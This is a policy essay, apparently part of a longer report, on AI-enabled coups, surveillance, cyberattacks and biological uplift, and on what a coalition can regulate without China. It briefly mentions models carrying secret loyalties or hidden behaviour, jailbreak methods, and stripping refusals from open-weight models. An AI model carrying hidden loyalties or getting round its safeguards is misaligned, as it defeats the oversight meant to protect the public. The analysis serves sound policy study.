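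The remaining danger is that a few people at a company or in government might keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The model could do the work of thousands of experts who might otherwise have objected or talked to a journalist. A rule could require the developer to keep records of internal use and to give other parts of the state access to the same capabilities. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

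A Chinese model might help these plotters plan, but it would not give them what they need, such as command of American drones or a loyal model inside American ministries. If anyone could download it, their opponents would have it too. Members can therefore reduce the risk of a coup at home even while capable models spread abroad.

They could still miss this risk if they wrote the wrong tests. The four dangers that Amodei's proposed law would test for do not include a seizure of power by humans. Tests for loss of control might uncover a secret loyalty, since they also look for hidden behaviour, but they would not reveal that three executives had kept an obedient model to themselves. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in each company would be more likely to notice that.

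### Rules that need no foreign partner

In his June essay, Amodei discusses the state's own use of AI separately from model testing. He wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officials. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Either arrangement would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders.

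He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by the police as well as the army, but allow them for defence against foreign enemies. He would also stop agencies from buying bulk data that Americans have given to private companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses in that case.

The Pentagon's contracts have made the limit on data purchases more pressing. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause the supplier adds no limits of its own, so the contract doesn't protect against misuse that the law allows. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans. Amodei points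 to another gap in the law, saying the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution.

Congress has not closed these gaps. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress to keep a renewal of Section 702 out of the annual defence bill and other must-pass bills. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The groups favour ending the data purchases and requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages collected under the law. They say officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

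Section 702 expired in June, but Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains that court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. A separate bill would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. It has sat in a House committee since April, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. The obstacles to all these rules are in American politics, and an agreement with Beijing would not remove them.

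China could still affect this kind of misuse indirectly. A government that fears falling behind China has a reason to build autonomous weapons quickly and keep its best models secret, and both make a coup easier. Amodei supports arming democracies with AI against autocracies, but he warns that democratic governments could use the same tools against their own people, because so few humans are needed to operate them.

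### Where the boundary gives way

If a government buys a Chinese surveillance system and uses it against its own citizens, the harm stays in that country, though the supply crosses a border. A coalition member can refuse to buy such a system and forbid its own companies to sell one, but a buyer outside the coalition may then buy from China instead. Anthropic claims that Chinese exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. It makes this claim to argue for tighter chip controls on its Chinese rivals, and it does not estimate how much repression the exports caused or how much would have happened without them.

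Members have more influence over data centres that their companies build in undemocratic countries. Amodei worries that a host government could seize one and use the models running there for its own ends. If the host used them against its own citizens, the harm would be domestic, but a member could have prevented it by barring the company from building there or keeping its best models on the site. This is one of the few ways a partial regime can protect people outside it.

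The harm also stays domestic when someone uses a foreign model against people in their own country. If a police force in a member state downloads a Chinese open-weight model to sort through protesters' messages, the police, the messages and the protesters are all in one country, so a law on police surveillance applies in full. Private abusers, such as stalkers or corrupt employers, are harder to stop because they may hide what they are doing, and a foreign model without safeguards makes abuse easier. But they don't have a state's records or police.

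Spying on foreigners is cross-border harm even when a democracy does it. The reforms that the advocacy groups want for Section 702 would protect Americans, but foreigners abroad would remain lawful targets, and AI makes it cheaper to read their messages too. Coalition members could agree to protect one another's citizens, but people in countries outside the coalition would not have that protection.

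A seizure of power in a leading AI state is the hardest case to keep within one country. It begins as domestic harm, but whoever wins also gains control of the country's models, weapons and foreign policy. Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves against a state that alone had very powerful AI. After a coup in the United States, the coalition would lose its strongest member, which would perhaps become its most dangerous opponent. Rules inside American laboratories and the American army therefore also protect people in Japan and Brazil. If a small group used AI to take over the Chinese state, members' domestic rules would not have prevented it, and the new rulers' actions abroad could harm members' citizens.

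### Governments as their own regulators

All these protections depend on governments accepting limits on themselves, and the people in power may have the most to gain from refusing. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports this objection. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to permit all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use emergency production powers to compel it to provide unrestricted services. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

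One reply is that a government contains people and institutions that can oppose one another. In August the District Court ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Congress can also resist. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a renewal of Section 702 that the House had passed. Voters then gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate surveillance and the White House's ties to industry.

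That reply has limits. The court protected a company's right to object, but the Pentagon can still buy from a supplier that doesn't, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised the same concerns. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the judge had earlier declined to settle the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and argues that Congress should settle it. Opposition parties do not always want to limit the state either. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Congress to renew Section 702 before his own party took control and a warrant requirement had a better chance of passing.

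The final ruling came six months after Trump's order, which was soon enough to help a company but might be far too late in a coup. A court order also has no effect if the armed forces ignore it. This is the best argument for building accountability into autonomous weapons before an army depends on them, while the officials who would have to accept this accountability still need human soldiers.

Other coalition members could in principle put pressure on an American government that used AI against its own people, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help make the most advanced chips. As a condition of membership, Amodei would require safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. But he says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not explain who would decide whether a member had broken this condition or what would happen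 if it had.

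## Cyberattacks with AI, and the time a head start gives defenders

An attacker on the internet needs only a weakness in somebody's computer and the skill to use it, and he can be anywhere in the world. A criminal in Oslo could run a Chinese model on a rented server in Singapore and shut down a port in Chile. Working across those borders takes him almost no effort, while each of the four governments can act against a different part of the attack. Norway can arrest him if it finds him, Singapore can make the server company check its customers, China can regulate the model's developer, and Chile can make the port secure its computers.

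If Chile were the only coalition member among the four, members could only defend the port, though they might have had some warning. When a developer in a member country finds that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, it can withhold the model from the public and give access to the people who maintain important software. Those maintainers can then repair the flaws the model finds before a comparable one appears outside the coalition.

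### Limiting a model's release

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but maintainers did patch the flaws it described in detail.

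Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company kept the restriction because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

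In October Anthropic replaced these arrangements with three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins. The next lets organisations stage authorised attacks to test security. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets each organisation in that group together with the American government, so a Japanese grid operator needs Washington's cooperation to get the best tools. A coalition agreement could guarantee such access to every member.

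OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, whereas ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview at all. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. This restriction works only as long as the public version's safeguards keep working.

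The companies chose these limits themselves, and one developer's restraint achieves little once another has the same capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, Anthropic's head start would have ended within weeks. A coalition could prevent that by requiring every member's developers to restrict releases, but it would need clear rules. Critics writing for Lawfare warn that an arbitrary review with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer.

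### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders with early access found flaws much faster than they could repair them. According to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

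Flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Before reporting a flaw, the company or an outside security firm usually reproduced it, reassessed its severity, checked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then had to design a patch, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

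Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, gives the company's own count from Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*), and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

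| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by May (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 |
| All open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November (Anthropic) | 5,087 | 629 |
| Entries in the public ledger in November (VulnCheck) | 7,349 | 217 |
| Flaws found by partners and by Anthropic's own scanning, as of October (Punto Informatico) | over 134,000 | over 9,300 |

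By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That figure understates their speed, because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

VulnCheck's total is lower because it counts only ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic counts every fix it knows of. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the 217 as the result of the whole project, but that figure leaves out the thousands of patches partners made to their own products. The trend in Garrity's count is still worrying, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total.

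Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier suspected that something was wrong with the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company has since published more, but its figures still need careful reading. It reports that 94% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were genuine, but that includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six more as minor. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reports duplicated one another.

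Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but there would also be few attacks if defenders had found these flaws before anyone else had a model that could.

The surge in discoveries extends well beyond the flaws Anthropic has recorded. In June, 21 well-known organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many flaws rated high or critical as in the highest month before the Mythos announcement, according to the research group Epoch AI.

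### How soon outside models catch up

The best estimate of how long defenders have comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

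AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so AISI estimated that it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline figure.

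To calculate each lag, AISI found a closed model with a similar score and subtracted its release date from that of the open model. The result shows how far behind the frontier open models were in the summer of 2026. AISI says it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched.

AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks have no human defenders or security software, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company. However, the testers did not try to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also warns against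 drawing conclusions about fields other than cyber.

The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests, and the models were cheap to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a later Chinese model released on 16 July, narrowed part of the gap. The company planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an average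 of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never hijacked the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven out of ten for the most capable closed models. Kimi K3 came out only 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

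The lag therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who can try many badly defended companies may accept one success in ten, and for him the head start was about three months. Someone who wants to break into a particular well-defended bank needs a more reliable model. In the displacement formula, the value *e*, which measures how well the outside model serves a blocked user, was already considerable for the first attacker and still low for the second. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 had begun to solve long attack scenarios that closed models first solved in early 2026, but that the best closed models were much more reliable.

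### Whether the patches arrive in time

A head start of four to seven months gives defenders roughly 120 to 210 days. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. Without delays, defenders can easily fix a flaw before outside models catch up. If reviewers confirm it in 30 days, the maintainer releases a patch 14 days later, and a hospital installs the patch after another 45, the whole process takes 89 days. But if reviewers take 100 days to get to the flaw, the maintainer needs 60 days, and the hospital installs updates only every three months, the process could take 250 days.

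Only one of these numbers comes from data. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. They had patched only 75 of 530 by then, so the average omits the unpatched flaws and presumably reflects the easy cases.

The queue for review is long. By 2 November, almost seven months after the project began, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had sent some of the others straight to maintainers. In October it launched a scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. Garrity says this shifts the work of checking reports to maintainers.

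Users are also unprotected until they install a patch. Anthropic warns that maintainers may have released a fix that few people have installed, and neither its totals nor VulnCheck's include installations. Unless Anthropic has missed some fixes, users have therefore closed at most the 12% of reported open-source flaws that have a patch.

Governments in the coalition could speed up every stage without China's agreement. They could pay for more reviewers, support the volunteers who maintain important software, and set deadlines for hospitals and power companies to install patches. Much of the benefit would reach people outside the coalition. Fixing a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, protects a hospital in Shanghai as well as one in Manchester if both install the update.

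### Restriction as a way to gain time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy analyst Helen Toner called this interval the *adaptation buffer*. It is the limited time after a capability appears in frontier models and before it spreads to everyone else, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner agrees that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but she disagrees with those who would keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

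She distinguishes between two policy targets. A *frontier target* is the most advanced models at any given time. Training them takes enormous computing clusters, so governments can hope to keep track of the few developers who do it. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid. Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, but the access effect soon makes it cheap.

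According to Toner, an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon required less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

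Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear nonproliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce it only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a frontier model, and Toner thinks export controls on them can make sense as a way to limit training. The controls do not help once a finished model can be downloaded.

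Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years. She also wants better forecasting, since the delay is useful only if defenders know what is coming. The restricted release of Mythos Preview fits her proposal well, but she disagrees with people who expect such restrictions to hold permanently.

If Toner is right, China's absence harms the coalition less than it may seem. Members cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a capable model, so they have a shorter buffer in which to prepare than they would under a treaty that included China. But even that treaty could not keep the capability scarce forever.

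### The case for resilience, and systems that nobody patches

A society is resilient if it suffers little harm even when attackers have capable models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for putting more effort into resilience because restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and because restrictions also block good uses. The second reason matters a lot in cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender trying to fix it.

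To build resilience beyond patching, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into widely used security software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) advocates AI systems that learn how a network normally behaves and respond to anything unusual. It also argues that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy.

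Opponents can reply that some systems will stay vulnerable however much warning their owners get. Toner concedes that infrastructure operators may find it extremely difficult to change their security practices. She also concedes that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no head start.

Old software is hard to patch, and many companies keep running it because upgrading might interrupt their business. IBM and Red Hat have a service that rewrites security fixes to suit older versions. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the service has repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, though the two companies have not said which libraries or how serious the flaws were. Customers get the fixes through the service, while everyone else has to wait for a public release.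 A small water company might run a pump controller whose manufacturer went bankrupt years ago, leaving nobody to write a patch.

The owner of such a controller can still protect it without a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records for detecting intruders. A government could also require the owner to disconnect the controller from the internet or replace it, although replacing equipment across a whole country may take far longer than seven months.

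Systems that cannot be patched are a good reason to delay the spread of dangerous models for as long as possible, but they do not make permanent restriction more feasible. If a pump controller will take five years to replace, its owner needs protection for all five. A coalition cannot provide that by holding back its own models if its rivals catch up in months.

### Attackers who do not need to wait

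The head start helps most against people who depend on models they can download or rent. A well-resourced state can instead employ some of the most skilled human hackers, and Anthropic says that even Mythos Preview did not surpass them. If the state has strong AI developers of its own, it may be able to use their models before release, so measuring the lag from release dates would overstate the time defenders have. It might also steal a model from a member's laboratory. Anthropic lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and all four were hacking foreign networks long before these models existed.

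Patching also hinders hostile states somewhat, since they can no longer use flaws that defenders have repaired, perhaps including some they had kept secret for years. But a state can spend months on a single target and succeed with one flaw that everybody else has missed. Even if China never joins the regime, a power company that installs its patches within four months has a good chance of stopping a criminal with a downloaded model, though it has much less protection against China's own intelligence services.

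## Biological weapons made easier by AI, and the models a regime does not cover

Software can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but a biological attack also takes physical work. Someone who has learned from an AI model how to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen. Each of those steps happens in a particular country, where a government can police people and regulate suppliers. A coalition therefore has more chances to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack. It also has more to lose if it fails, because a contagious disease can reach all its members wherever the outbreak began.

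The table follows the route from the model to the victims and assumes that the attacker uses a model from outside the regime.

| Stage | What members can do | Does it work against an outside model? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a capable model | Check customers; guard model weights against theft | No, it protects only members' own models |
| Expert guidance | Make models refuse and filter their answers | No, members do not control the outside model's answers |
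| Materials and laboratory work | Screen DNA orders; license exports of equipment | Yes, where the supplier is in a member state |
| Release | Police work and intelligence | Yes, mainly on members' own territory |
| Spread | Disease surveillance, vaccines, treatment | Yes, wherever the outbreak began |

Rules on AI developers affect only access and guidance. The research organisation RAND holds that no single safeguard is enough. It recommends combining limits on access with ingredient screening, misuse detection, deterrence and response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

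The right mix of defences depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysis argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly fail against a state programme, which other states have to deter. A state has its own scientists and laboratories, and perhaps its own AI developers. A partial regime's safeguards and screening can therefore help mainly against individuals and small groups.

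### How much a model helps a novice

Researchers use *uplift* to mean the help a model gives beyond what the internet already offers. If uplift is small, it matters little that models outside the regime lack safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which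 group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This was the study's main measure, and chance could easily explain the difference. The models seemed to help more with individual tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

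Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The range around that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the novices' chances or cut them by about a quarter.

The trial is weaker reassurance than its main result suggests. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but so few people in either group did that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, but participants could not study outside their four-hour sessions or ask another person for help, and a determined attacker could do both.

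Models help much more with work on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those who could use models were about four times as accurate as those who could not. Experts without models answered four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so this does not show that a novice with a model is generally better than a virologist.

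The novices also got less out of the models than the models could provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of practical virology, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. If people learn to use models better, or models need less direction, novices could improve a great deal even without models that are better at biology.

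Researchers disagree about why so few people succeeded in the laboratory. One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Which explanation is right affects how long the barrier will last, because a better model can correct bad advice but cannot replace hands-on practice. Only another laboratory trial could show how many more novices would finish with the newer models.

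### Whether the remaining steps are protection enough

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an untrained attacker with better advice would still be very unlikely to succeed, because building a weapon takes many steps and all of them have to work. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of success. If a model made one step certain, that chance would only double, to about 1.6%. Olvera thinks that models help substantially with planning and sourcing, but that most of the other steps depend on equipment and manual skill.

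By the same arithmetic, a model that helps a little with every step could greatly increase the chance of completing the whole chain. If it multiplied the chance of success at each step by 1.4, roughly the estimate from Hong's trial, each step would have a 70% chance of success and the whole chain about 8%, ten times the chance without the model. Across ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 8% to about 57%. Hong's estimate is too uncertain to support these figures as a forecast, and nobody has tested it on a complete chain of steps.

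*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, disputes the premise that the work is so demanding. They say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and they conclude that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio's scientists have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. If nearly everyone fails in the laboratory, as Olvera estimates, a coalition can tolerate a good deal of leakage from outside models, but if basic skills are enough, it needs controls on materials soon.

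While this dispute continued, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in acquiring such weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. The companies' decisions show that they could not exclude the risk, but are weaker evidence that a novice could actually develop such a weapon.

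### What outside models will answer

The evidence on *e*, the displacement formula's term for how useful an outside model is to a blocked user, covers how capable outside models are in biology and how readily they answer.

In July 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that did well in the hacking tests described earlier. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model's general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. On a set of science problems that includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while three leading American models scored between 79% and 83%. General science problems do not test weapons work, but these scores give no sign that GLM-5.2 is especially weak in biology.

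CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. It answered fewer than other Chinese models but far more than American models, and it answered in more detail. Published methods of getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer might still have been misleading.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a harsher result from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and misuse. In SaferAI's tests, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. SaferAI and CAISI probably asked different questions. The discrepancy matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can remove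 its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

Other Chinese models may be further behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag in overall capability for DeepSeek V4, which was tested in April. CAISI's published account of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covers only hacking. The AI Security Institute's warning about its cyber results implies that the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

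Even with that uncertainty, GLM-5.2 matches a model newer than any that participants in Hong's trial used. If its biological ability has kept pace with its general ability, anyone can now download help at least as good as those participants had, and no developer can withdraw it. Members' safeguards would then matter mainly for abilities that have appeared since.

Those safeguards are also imperfect. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. The models dated from mid-2025, and much of that information also has legitimate uses, so the figure doesn't measure the share of real attacks that the safeguards would have missed. But a coalition cannot assume that its members' models block nearly everyone and that all remaining risk comes from China.

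### Judging a release by what is already available

Before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and letting the model browse the web. This test is more realistic than counting refusals, since an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model.

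The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, at least one open-weight model already published by another developer scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capabilities of open models, and OpenAI released it.

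This comparison is sensible for displacement, because a blocked user who can already download an equally good model gains little from another. It works less well when every developer reasons the same way. If each new open-weight model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the best available model is 63% more useful.

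A coalition that judged releases only by comparison with existing models would also let outsiders set its standard. Each time a Chinese company published a more dangerous model, a member's developers could argue that matching it did no further harm. OpenAI used a fixed limit as well as a comparison. Its safety group checked whether even the retrained model reached the High level. A fixed limit suits a coalition better because it stays the same when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, though it sometimes forbids a release that would add little danger.

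A threshold based on training compute would miss AlphaFold and could miss other specialised biological models. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to generate complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. Such research has medical uses. Members could write separate rules for specialised models, but they would have to decide which of many research tools were dangerous enough to regulate.

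If models outside the regime eventually reach any given level of biological skill, members' restrictions provide only an adaptation buffer, as they do for hacking. The buffer is harder to use in biology because defences can take longer to prepare. A software company may repair a flaw in two weeks, while a government that learns of a new biological threat may need years to develop a vaccine and the capacity to make enough of it. This is a reason to hold dangerous models back for longer and to start on other defences before the models arrive.

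### Checking orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. It can refuse a suspicious order no matter which AI model advised the customer.

American companies have screened DNA orders largely by choice. On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would make screening compulsory under rules written by the secretary of commerce. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, explain that companies would have to screen both their orders and their customers. The European Commission had proposed its own screening requirements in December 2025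 as part of a Biotech Act. Neither proposal would let the US or the EU inspect a company that makes and sells DNA only in China.

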